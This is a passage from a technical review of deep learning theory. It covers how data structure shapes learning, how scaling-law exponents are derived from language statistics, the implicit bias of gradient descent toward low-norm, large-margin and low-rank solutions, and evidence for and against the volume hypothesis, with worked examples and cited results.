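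The proof covers only the first level, but the experiments support the rest. In a trained network with the settings above, swapping synonyms had little effect on the hidden values from the second layer on. For each level higher in the hierarchy, the swaps stopped having much effect one layer later. The network became insensitive to these swaps at about the training-set size where the test error fell.

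Three further experiments show what the result depends on:

- Networks with one hidden layer learned a two-level version only after training on a substantial share of all possible strings.
- Deep networks in the lazy regime needed a number of examples that grew exponentially with the length of the string, even when their layers matched the levels of the grammar.
- When the researchers chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, in most cases even after training on more than 90% of all strings.

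The last experiment is the most informative because it keeps the composition and removes only the correlations. With two classes, two symbols and two synonyms, the task becomes parity. A small network can represent a compositional task, but for gradient descent to learn it, the low-level parts must also correlate with the label.

It is less clear how well this model describes photographs. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR10, with ten classes, should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples to learn if it has three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol. That is about what modern networks need, but the range is wide, and nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in CIFAR10. The model also leaves out two features of real images: some parts are ambiguous, and some are much more common than others.

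### Predicting scaling laws

Real text allows a more exacting test. When data are the limiting resource, the test loss of a language model falls with the number of training tokens P approximately as

loss = L∞ + C · P^(−α),

where L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of data removes. Similar power laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of computation. These neural scaling laws guide decisions about how large to make a model and how much text to train it on. Simon and colleagues write that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or what determines the exponent. They consider predicting the exponent in advance a decisive test for any theory.

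*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts α from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. For an ideal predictor that sees the previous n tokens, the gap between this uncertainty and its limit shrinks as n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. For tokens n apart, it falls approximately as n^(−β).

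The argument again compares correlations with sampling noise. In a text of P tokens the noise is about 1/√P, so correlations are visible only up to the distance where n^(−β) equals P^(−½), which is

n = P^(1/(2β)).

Suppose the network can't use tokens beyond this distance, but quickly learns to use those within it. Its loss then exceeds L∞ by about n^(−γ), and substituting for n gives

α = γ/(2β).

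| Text | γ | β | Predicted α | Fall in the excess loss from ten times as much text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (stories written by language models) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | 35% |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | 28% |

They trained transformers from scratch on both collections, and the measured learning curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. The theory also predicts how the loss at each context length should change with the amount of text. After they rescaled these curves using β and γ, the curves nearly coincided. This is stronger evidence than the two exponents alone, because many theories could predict two numbers roughly correctly.

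Cagnetta and colleagues needed trained networks as well as raw text to make the prediction. There are too many possible contexts to count, so they estimated γ from the networks' losses. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. On WikiText the correlations follow two different power laws, and they used the one for short distances. The usable context in their experiments was a few tens of tokens, while large language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. Cagnetta and colleagues also expect the formula to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which can't learn quickly enough from the tokens in the usable context.

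Other explanations of scaling laws have not been ruled out. Some derive the exponent from the dimension of the data manifold, and others from skills or facts whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling for networks trained on random walks on graphs, even though the data had no explicit power law. Power laws in the data may therefore be sufficient but not necessary for a scaling law. Simon and colleagues add that the exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser.

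### Similar representations

If the structure of the data determines what networks learn, different networks trained on similar data should have similar hidden values. To test this, researchers give two networks the same photographs and record which photographs each network represents similarly. They can compare these records even if the networks have different numbers of units.

Simon and colleagues review many such comparisons. Networks often have similar representations even when they differ in random start, width, architecture, training images or objective. In 2024 Huh and colleagues found that better language models represent the world more like vision models do. In a more direct comparison, two image generators, one convolutional and one a transformer, produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

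But there are many ways to measure how similar two networks' representations are. Some compare all the distances between items, while others check only whether each item has the same nearest neighbours. A third method, called stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and tests whether the combination works. These measures can give different results, because two networks can place the same photographs closest to a given cat but differ in how far they place cats from lorries. Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends crucially on which measure one uses. The claim that all large models approach one universal representation therefore goes beyond the evidence.

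Even if the convergence is real, the data may not be the cause, since all these networks learned by some form of gradient descent. Theorists have proved that in deep linear networks, SGD's bias toward certain solutions can produce convergence. The data also don't always determine which solution a network learns, because networks trained on modular addition can learn different procedures for it.

### Learning as a search for programs

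Some researchers combine these observations into a bolder hypothesis that deep learning works because it searches for short programs that explain the data. The idea goes back to Solomonoff, who in the 1960s described an ideal but uncomputable method of prediction. It averages the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of K bits an initial weight of about 2^(−K) and shifting weight towards programs that have predicted well. The average gives the observed data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that a program of K bits gives them. Its total loss, measured in bits, is therefore at most K more than that program's, however long the data go on.

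The best evidence that networks do something similar comes from looking inside them. The network that learned modular addition used a compact trigonometric procedure rather than a table of answers. In 2020 Olah and colleagues traced the connections in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, and found that its car detector combines detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the right arrangement. Those detectors combine detectors for simpler shapes. The network uses the same edge detectors for many objects, much as a program reuses subroutines.

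The hypothesis would also give several puzzles a common explanation. A function with a short, fast program has a small circuit, so a network of practical size can represent it. Photographs with true labels have a fairly short explanation, while random labels have no description shorter than a list of them, so the same network would generalise from true labels and memorise random ones. Different networks would learn similar representations because few short programs fit the data.

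Critics reply that this may be a grand name for fitting functions. Every function that a network computes is also a program, including the one it computes after memorising random labels. Requiring the program to consist of parts with few inputs doesn't help, since all efficiently computable functions have that form. (The name causes confusion too, because program synthesis is an established field whose methods include searching through programs one by one. "Program induction" would be closer.)

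Supporters answer that polynomial regression also fits functions, but nobody thinks it discovers mechanisms. They claim that deep learning can express almost any efficient program and is biased towards simple ones. This claim goes beyond function fitting, but some critics find it unsurprising. They would expect networks to reuse intermediate results and to find solutions that are fairly simple, though not the simplest, and quite messy, as in biological organisms. The two sides then disagree about how strong the bias towards simplicity is, and settling that would require a way to measure the length of a network's program. Simon and colleagues list as an open problem whether deep networks minimise any precise kind of complexity, and if so which.

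Clean reconstructions like the one for modular addition are also rare. Supporters compare this to studying a microprocessor by measuring individual transistors, which would reveal little about the software it runs. Failing to find a program therefore doesn't prove there is none, but this also makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

Supporters recognise two gaps. The first is how a network's weights represent a program. A network that has memorised the whole table for modular addition gives the same outputs as one that uses trigonometry, so the program must depend on the weights and not only on the function. But programs are discrete and weights vary continuously, so if you move the weights gradually from one network to the other, there is no obvious point at which one program ends and the other begins. A network with units that never switch on behaves like a smaller network, so its effective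 size can change while its number of weights stays the same. This may be a clue, but nobody has turned it into a general definition.

The other gap is that the existence of a compact program doesn't show that gradient descent will find it. Even approximate versions of Solomonoff's method take exponential time, while gradient descent follows local slopes and finishes in days or weeks. The parity of 25 bits out of 50 has a very short program. Solomonoff's method would find it after roughly as many examples as the program has bits, but gradient descent from an ordinary random start doesn't. If deep learning is a search for programs, it seems to find mainly those whose parts improve the predictions before the whole program is in place.

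## Does gradient descent itself favour solutions that generalise?

A large network has infinitely many weight settings that fit its training data, and some of them do badly on new data. The training loss is equally low for all of them, so the regularity of photographs and text can't fully explain why training ends at a setting that does well on new data. Many researchers think the rest of the explanation is implicit regularisation, meaning that gradient descent favours some of these settings over others even though the loss contains no penalty that does so.

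Researchers hope to find a quantity R, such as the length of the weight vector, that gradient descent minimises among all the solutions that fit the training data. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, point out that the idea would be empty if R meant only "whatever makes networks generalise", so researchers have to identify R without using test data.

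### The fit nearest the start

Suppose we train a linear predictor w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on one example, with input (1, 2) and target 5. It fits the example whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The weights (w₁, w₂) that fit form a line that includes (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2), and gradient descent starting from zero weights ends at (1, 2).

The gradient of the squared error is 2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the input (1, 2), so every step moves the weights along that direction. If they start at zero, they stay multiples of (1, 2), and the only multiple on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 is (1, 2) itself. This is the fit closest to zero, because the direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line. Its norm, the length of the weight vector, is about 2.24, compared with 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). With more examples, each step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, and by the same argument gradient descent from zero reaches the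 fit with the smallest norm.

Starting from different weights gives a different fit. From (3, 0), the weights move along (1, 2) to (3.4, 0.8), the fit closest to (3, 0). Both fits match the training example, but for the new input (2, −1), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 6. The starting weights already gave these predictions, and training did not change them because the new input is perpendicular to the training input.

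Whether the least-norm fit generalises depends on the rule behind the data. If the rule is x₁ + 2x₂, the least-norm weights (1, 2) are exactly right. If the rule is 5x₁, the right answer for the input (1, 0) is 5, but those weights give 1.

The preference also depends on how the weights enter the function. If we write w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂² and run gradient flow on u₁ and u₂ instead, the predictor can still compute every function with nonnegative w₁ and w₂. But by the chain rule, each weight now changes at a rate proportional to its own size, so the weights grow exponentially, and w₂ has twice the growth rate of w₁ because its input is twice as large. If both weights start at 0.01, training ends at about (0.16, 2.42). If they start at 0.0001, it ends at about (0.02, 2.49). As the starting weights approach zero, the result approaches (0, 2.5), which is the fit with the smallest sum of absolute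 values. That sum is 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2).

Minimising the sum of absolute values favours fits that use few inputs. In 2020 Woodworth and colleagues studied a related kind of network and worked out how the minimised quantity changes from this sum to the ordinary norm as the starting weights get larger.

### The largest margin

Classifiers are usually trained with a loss that never reaches zero. If the labels are +1 and −1, an example's margin is its label multiplied by the output, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). Suppose the data are linearly separable, so that some linear classifier gets every example right. Multiplying its weights by ten lowers the loss but leaves every decision the same, because the decisions depend only on the direction of the weights. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, so training can't end at a fit of least norm.

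Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the one with the largest margin, which places the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. The support vector machine, an older method, computes the same boundary directly.

The exponential in the loss causes this. An example with margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with margin 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one with margin 10. Once the weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20, and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually, only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the weights, and each of them pushes the boundary away from itself.

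The starting weights make no difference in the long run, but their influence fades very slowly. After t steps, the loss falls as 1/t, while the distance to the best direction typically falls only as 1/log(t). Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss drops by a factor of about 1,000, but the distance only halves. Soudry and colleagues think this may be why networks often keep improving on new data after their training error has reached zero. They also stress that the result is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam has a different bias.

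Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by c^L, for some fixed L. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. For example, doubling both weights of the two-layer network w₂ · max(0, w₁x) quadruples its output. The normalised margin is the smallest margin on any training example, divided by |w|^L. Lyu and Li proved that once the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases under gradient flow.

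But it can rise very slowly. In their experiment on handwritten digits, it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012.

For deep networks, the guarantee about the final direction is also weaker. Lyu and Li proved that this direction is a KKT point of the margin problem, which is the constrained equivalent of a point where all the slopes are zero. Such a point need not be a good solution. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) showed that the direction is the global optimum for fully connected linear networks of any depth, but may not even be a local optimum for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

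A network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. Suppose it is trained on two examples with label +1 and inputs (1, 0.25) and (−1, 0.25). If the first unit has a positive output weight and input weights that point almost straight up, it is active on both examples and learns to classify both correctly. If the second unit's input weights point straight down, it is inactive on both, so it receives no gradient and never changes. The first unit's input weights grow along (0, 1). To reach a margin of 1 this way, the squared weights must sum to at least 8. With a separate unit for each example, a sum of 3.9 would be enough, so gradient flow ends with about half of the largest possible normalised margin. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for some datasets, ordinary random initialisation leads to such failures with a fixed positive probability.

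The architecture affects which predictor has the largest margin. All linear networks compute w · x for some w, but Vardi and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which minimising the norm of the layers' weights affects w differently depending on the architecture. In a fully connected network, it minimises the ordinary norm of w. In a diagonal network, where each input has its own chain of weights, it favours a w that uses few inputs, and does so more strongly with more layers. In certain convolutional networks, it favours a w made of few frequencies.

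### Learning the strongest part first

Deep linear networks also have a preferred order of learning. The smallest one multiplies two weights, u and v. Suppose gradient flow fits their product to a target strength s, with the loss ½(uv − s)². Then

du/dt = v(s − uv) and dv/dt = u(s − uv).

If u and v start out equal, they stay equal. Writing m for uv, the product rule gives

dm/dt = (u² + v²)(s − m) = 2m(s − m).

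While m is tiny, s − m is almost s, so m grows as e^(2st). From a start of m₀, it takes a time of about

log(1/m₀)/(2s)

to become noticeable, and then it quickly levels off at s. A strength of 4 is therefore learned about four times sooner than a strength of 1. If m₀ is one millionth, the two products get halfway to their targets at times 1.9 and 6.9, and this ratio approaches four as m₀ shrinks. At time 3, the first product has almost exactly reached its target, while the second is still at 0.0004.

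The multiplication causes the delay. A single weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w and, starting near zero, would get halfway to s at time 0.69, whatever the strength s.

*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) uses this calculation to explain how gradient descent fits a product of two matrices. If the target is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues and training starts from a small multiple of the identity, each eigenvalue of the product evolves separately under the same equation. The product then acquires the target's components one by one, largest eigenvalue first.

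The order has lasting effects when the data are incomplete. Matrix completion means filling in a table from some of its entries, for example to predict how viewers would rate films they haven't seen. The rank of a table is the number of components needed to build it, where each component is one pattern over the rows multiplied by one pattern over the columns. A 100 × 100 table has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is 5, fewer than 1,000 numbers determine it. A product of two 100 × 100 matrices can represent any table of that size, yet gradient descent starting from small values tends to find one of low rank. A component grows only while there is error left for it to correct, so once a few components fit the observed entries, the rest stay near zero.

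Depth strengthens the effect. Arora and colleagues showed that, in a product of N matrices, the rate at which each singular value changes includes a factor of its own size raised to the power 2 − 2/N. If one singular value is 100 times as large as another, this factor makes it grow 100 times as fast with two matrices, about 460 times with three and 1,000 times with four. When they filled in 100 × 100 tables of rank 5 and 10 from few known entries, products of three or four matrices were clearly more accurate than products of two. With many known entries, all did well.

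Li and colleagues found a simple algorithm that describes the whole process for a product of two matrices. It finds the best fit of rank 1, adds a tiny component in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, finds the best nearby fit of rank 2, and so on until it can't lower the loss any further. They proved under some assumptions that gradient flow follows the same path when the initial values are vanishingly small. Their results for products of more than two matrices suggest that the initial values don't have to be as small there, which makes the effect more likely in practice.

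Ordinary nonlinear networks also tend to fit simple functions first. In 2018 Rahaman and colleagues trained ReLU networks on sums of sine waves and found that the networks fitted the low-frequency waves before the high-frequency ones. In lazy training, where the network's features barely change, the training errors r follow the equation dr/dt = −Kr, where K is the tangent kernel matrix. An error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue k therefore shrinks as e^(−kt). The largest eigenvalues usually belong to slowly varying functions, so the network fits those first. No equally general theorem exists for networks whose features change.

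Networks that learn simple functions first can still end up with complex ones, as they do when they memorise random labels. But if a simple function already fits all the data, little error is left to drive further training. Learning simple functions first can therefore explain good generalisation only if a fairly simple function fits the true labels.

The preference can also do harm. In the example with w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², training almost ignores the first input because the second is larger, although both carry the same information about the target. If the second input later becomes unreliable, the predictor fails. Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks trained on artificial data with several fully predictive features can rely on the simplest one and ignore the rest.

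### The dispute over norms

In *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) proposed the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, as R for matrix factorisation. They noticed that gradient descent found matrices with a low nuclear norm, and conjectured that with small enough steps and a start close enough to zero, it finds the fit with the lowest nuclear norm. They proved this for the special case where the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order in which they are multiplied doesn't matter.

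The conjecture was attractive because other researchers had already proved that, given enough observed entries, choosing the table with the smallest nuclear norm that matches them recovers a low-rank table exactly. Arora and colleagues found reasons to doubt the conjecture. They extended its proof for the special case to products of any number of matrices, so the theory implied that depth, the number of matrices multiplied, makes no difference, but in their experiments it did. They also compared gradient descent with minimising the nuclear norm. The two agreed when many entries were observed, but when there were few, gradient descent found tables with lower effective rank (a continuous version of rank) and higher nuclear norm, which were closer to the true table.

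Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, then ruled out every norm with one small table:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | z (unseen) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every norm grows without limit as z does, so minimising a norm keeps z bounded. The nuclear norm, for instance, is smallest at z = 0. The table has rank 2 for every z, but it gets closer to rank 1 as z grows, so minimising a norm keeps it further from rank 1. At z = 10, for example, its singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1.

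Razin and Cohen proved that, with probability at least one half over the random start, gradient flow sends z, the top-left entry of the product matrix, towards infinity. The matrix's determinant, which is z times the bottom-right entry minus the product of the other two entries, can't change sign during training. If it starts positive, z times the bottom-right entry must stay greater than the product of the other two. As the loss falls, those two approach 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0, so z must grow. When the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01, z must be about 100 or more.

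Li and colleagues separately refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture with a counterexample in the setting where Gunasekar and colleagues had stated it. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank describes gradient descent's preference better than any norm does. They found a similar tendency in experiments on tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain type of nonlinear network. But their table is another case where a preference for simplicity hurts, because if the true value of z is 0, the prediction for the unseen entry gets worse as training continues.

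### A single ReLU

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no suitable R exists, even one that isn't a norm, for a network with a single ReLU, max(0, w · x), trained from zero with squared error. If the ReLU is replaced by a function that always increases, a fit requires w · x to take one particular value on each example. The problem is then the same as for a linear predictor, and if gradient flow reaches a fit, it is the one closest to the starting point. The result for a ReLU differs because any value of w · x at or below zero fits a target of 0.

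Their example has three training points, with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, g, g) and targets 16, 18 and 0. The first two points force the first two weights to be 5 and −1. For any positive g, the third weight can take any value up to 1 and still fit the third point, so the set of fits doesn't depend on g. The fit with the smallest norm is (5, −1, 0).

Early in training the second weight rises, which gives the third example a positive output. Gradient flow lowers the third weight to correct this. Then the second weight turns negative, the ReLU switches off for the third example, and the third weight stops changing, at about −0.04 for g = 1, −0.11 for g = 2 and −0.21 for g = 5. If gradient flow minimised some R(w) among the fits, all three end points would minimise R over the same set, so R would be equal at all three. Vardi and Shamir extended this argument to show that R must have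 the same value at every w except zero, so it cannot explain which fit gradient flow reaches.

They proved a similar result for a ReLU with a trainable output weight v. In that case, R can capture only the fact that gradient flow keeps v² − |w|² constant. Keeping this difference constant doesn't limit the size of the weights or make them sparse.

These results rule out an exact description by the weights alone, but not an approximate one. For the single ReLU, Vardi and Shamir also proved that the final norm is at most twice the least possible norm, which is enough to derive a useful generalisation guarantee when the least norm is small. An R that also depends on the training data might work too, though it would have to be simple. (An R that is 0 at whatever weights training reaches and 1 everywhere else is always correct and explains nothing.)

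### Random batches

The results so far concern gradient descent without random batches. Many people have instead credited the noise from small batches with steering training towards solutions that generalise. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SGD and with full-batch gradient descent.

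| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The 20-point gap between the first two rows is weak evidence about the effect of batch noise, since the full-batch run took only 300 steps. Gradient clipping, which limits the length of each step, made the spikes in the loss less severe. With clipping, full-batch descent reached about the same training loss as SGD, but its error on held-out images was still about 6%, compared with 4% for SGD. Batch noise might explain this smaller gap.

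The gradient penalty comes from a calculation about finite steps. One step of gradient descent subtracts η∇L. Gradient flow over the same stretch follows a curve, and to the next order of accuracy it subtracts η∇L − ½η²H∇L, where H is the Hessian. Since 2H∇L is the gradient of |∇L|², gradient descent follows, to this accuracy, the gradient flow of a different loss:

L + (η/4)|∇L|².

Barrett and Dherin derived this in 2020. For SGD, the corresponding penalty is η/4 times the average of |∇L_B|² over the batches B. The average of the squares exceeds the square of the average by the spread, so SGD also penalises disagreement between batches. (The calculation assumes small steps, so it can't be trusted along the sharpest directions at the edge of stability, where a separate sharpness penalty arises.)

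Geiping and colleagues added the penalty for batches to the full-batch loss, using fixed blocks of 32 images, and this closed the gap. Adding a similar penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has it implicitly. Simple random noise did not reproduce the benefit of small batches. Multiplicative gradient noise raised the accuracy of the basic full-batch run only from 75.42% to 79.25%, and additive noise lowered it to 61.41%.

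These runs still cropped and mirrored the images at random. To remove that randomness, the researchers prepared ten altered copies of each image in advance and reused them throughout. Full-batch descent then reached 95.11%, and SGD on the same images reached 95.20%.

Random batches are therefore unnecessary for good generalisation, at least on CIFAR-10. The experiment doesn't refute implicit regularisation, because full-batch descent needed an explicit penalty in place of batch noise to gain the last two percentage points of accuracy. But it limits how much batch noise can explain, since full-batch descent reached 93.85% without the noise or the penalty. Every run used gradients, so the experiment doesn't test whether solutions found without them would generalise as well.

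### Measuring the bias in real networks

Most of these theorems are about networks that nobody uses in practice. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the bias directly. They assume that the trained weights minimise the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R, so the gradients of the two terms cancel and −∇L = ∇R. They choose a form for R, such as λ|w|², and find the λ that brings ∇R closest to −∇L. The share of the squared gradient that R accounts for shows how well R describes the bias.

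The method gave the right answer in two cases where the answer was already known. In linear regression, stopping gradient descent early is exactly equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty that weakens as training continues. With ten weights, the penalty is a matrix with 55 unknown numbers, and one trained model provides only ten equations. Combining models trained on ten datasets recovered the whole matrix. The method also recovered Barrett and Dherin's factor of η/4 from the path the weights took.

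It was less successful with dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. Theorists had shown that in linear models dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights. Rudoler and colleagues found that in networks trained on handwritten digits, a single penalty of this kind accounted for only a small part of the gradient. Retraining with the fitted penalty in place of dropout didn't reproduce the original test performance. A richer R might do better, but researchers would have to guess its form before fitting it.

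In the lazy regime, gradient flow reaches the fit closest to its starting weights, as it does for w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Whittle and colleagues used geometry to prove that it generally doesn't reach the closest fit in wide networks whose features change. For example, suppose the product w₁w₂ has to equal 1 and training starts at (3, −1). Gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² at 8 and ends at about (2.85, 0.35), but the closest fit is about (3.13, 0.32).

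Whittle and colleagues replace the straight-line distance with the shortest distance along the curved surface that gradient flow can follow from its starting point. They conclude that no norm of the weights describes the bias of the networks they study. Their proofs assume smooth units, gradient flow and a condition that keeps the tangent kernel's eigenvalues away from zero, so they don't cover ReLUs or Adam.

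The theory can be tested on pretrained networks. If the starting weights already contain useful features, penalising squared weights, or the straight-line distance from the starting weights, should damage those features. Whittle and colleagues adapted an image network to estimate people's ages and a language model to predict review scores. With strong regularisation, both penalties greatly raised the test error, while a penalty on the length of the training path raised it much less. With weak regularisation and early stopping, all three performed about the same.

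However, the theory is partly circular as a description of what gradient flow selects. It defines the curved surface as the set of weights from which gradient flow ends at the same fit, so finding that fit still requires training the model.

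## Would any solution that fits the data generalise as well?

According to the volume hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than those that don't. If this is true, gradient descent would not need to favour settings that generalise well, because almost any setting that fits the training data would also do well on new data.

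The idea came from noticing that networks generalise with many different optimisers. For example, full-batch gradient descent does almost as well as SGD on CIFAR-10. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) compared 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods on a VGG network. All generalised far better than a linear model, although some did better than others. According to *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), the 2020 study also found that minima reached by training with extra, wrongly labelled examples took up much less volume than those reached with the original data.

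Researchers measure volume by choosing a probability distribution over the weights, such as one where each weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The volume of a set of weight settings is the probability that a random draw lands in it. Researchers can test the hypothesis with a procedure called guess and check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data. If the hypothesis is right, the network with those weights should usually generalise well.

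### Many settings, few functions

A small network shows why random weights favour some functions over others. It computes v₁ · max(0, u₁x) + v₂ · max(0, u₂x), and each of its four weights can be −1, 0 or 1. It has 3⁴ = 81 settings but can compute only 13 functions.

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Zero for every x | 29 |
| max(0, x), or one of its three mirror images | 10 each |
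| x, the absolute value of x, or the negative of either | 2 each |
| 2 · max(0, x), or one of its three mirror images | 1 each |

Functions that need only one of the two hidden units tend to be produced by more weight settings, because the other unit can be switched off in several ways. For example, if its output weight is zero, its input weight can have any value.

Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1. Of the fourteen settings that fit it, ten compute max(0, x), two compute x and two compute the absolute value of x. A setting chosen at random from these fourteen computes the true rule 71% of the time if that rule is max(0, x), but only 14% of the time if it is x.

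So whether typical fits generalise depends on the rule behind the data. For this reason, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that volume can't be a basic explanation. They think the bias towards simple functions is more fundamental, because it depends only on the network and the distribution of its weights.

In 2019 Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis studied this bias in larger networks. The probability that random weights compute a particular function varied by orders of magnitude, and it fell roughly exponentially as the function's description got longer. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues found that the bias weakens and generalisation gets worse when networks are in a "chaotic" regime. But a simple function can still have a small volume. In the example, only two of the 81 settings compute the function x, which is about as simple as a function can be.

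Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler. Such a sampler starts with a distribution over the weights and keeps only the settings that fit the data. It therefore picks each function in proportion to the volume of fitting settings that produce it, as guess and check does. If SGD does nearly the same, the optimiser's own biases have only a minor effect on which function it learns. However, Pakman and colleagues point out that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers.

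### Guessing until the data fit

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tried guess and check on real images. The task was to tell apart two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10, given 2 to 32 training images. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Some choices of weights classify every training image correctly but get 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the guessed networks did much better than linear models and about as well as networks trained by SGD.

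For that comparison, Chiang and colleagues used only networks with similar training losses, after rescaling the weights, according to their slides for a talk on the paper. Without this restriction, SGD would have done much better, because most of the guessed networks had higher losses.

Chiang and colleagues also tried other methods without gradients on larger training sets and more classes. Pattern Search changes one weight at a time, and a greedy search tries random changes near the best setting found so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD. But neither method chooses at random among the solutions that fit the training data, so the researchers acknowledge that these results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

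Guess and check works only on tiny problems. Coin tosses would label 32 images correctly once in about 4.3 billion attempts. Random networks can beat coin tosses on easy tasks, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of images. With ten classes, random guesses would label 30 images correctly once in 10^30 attempts, and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once in 10^50,000.

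*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 fitted networks for each method. Guess and check averaged 82.8% accuracy on test images, and SGD averaged 83.6% when it started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment. But SGD reached 96.3% when it started from the smaller random weights that people normally use.

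The large starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They produce large outputs, so once the network classifies the training images correctly, the loss and its slopes are almost zero. SGD then nearly stops, while the boundary between the classes is still close to some of the images. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from those images. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because it doesn't change which class a ReLU network predicts.

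Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks fitted the training images perfectly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. On these tasks, SGD reaches fits that are better than typical ones and take up only a small part of the volume. This is evidence that the hypothesis fails for very small training sets.

### More training data

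Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2026 with larger training sets. They used a technique from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of the parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, typical parameter settings with low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by carefully tuned SGD.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They trained networks on 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST and of Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so measuring volume meant counting weight settings. Their basic network had 75,958 weights and therefore 2^75,958 possible settings.

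They estimated the counts with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. It keeps an estimate g of the number of settings for each pair of training and test accuracies, and takes a random walk through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It accepts each move with probability

min(1, g(old pair) / g(new pair)),

and after each step it multiplies the estimate for the current pair by a factor above 1. Pairs that the walk visits often get high estimates, which makes the walk less likely to return to them, so it also reaches very rare pairs. Once it has visited all pairs about equally often, the algorithm reduces the factor and starts another round. At the end, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

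The table shows test accuracy for the basic network. The column for random fits gives the most common accuracy among perfect fits.

| Dataset | Training images | Random fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
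| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

The advantage of gradient training mostly shrank as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

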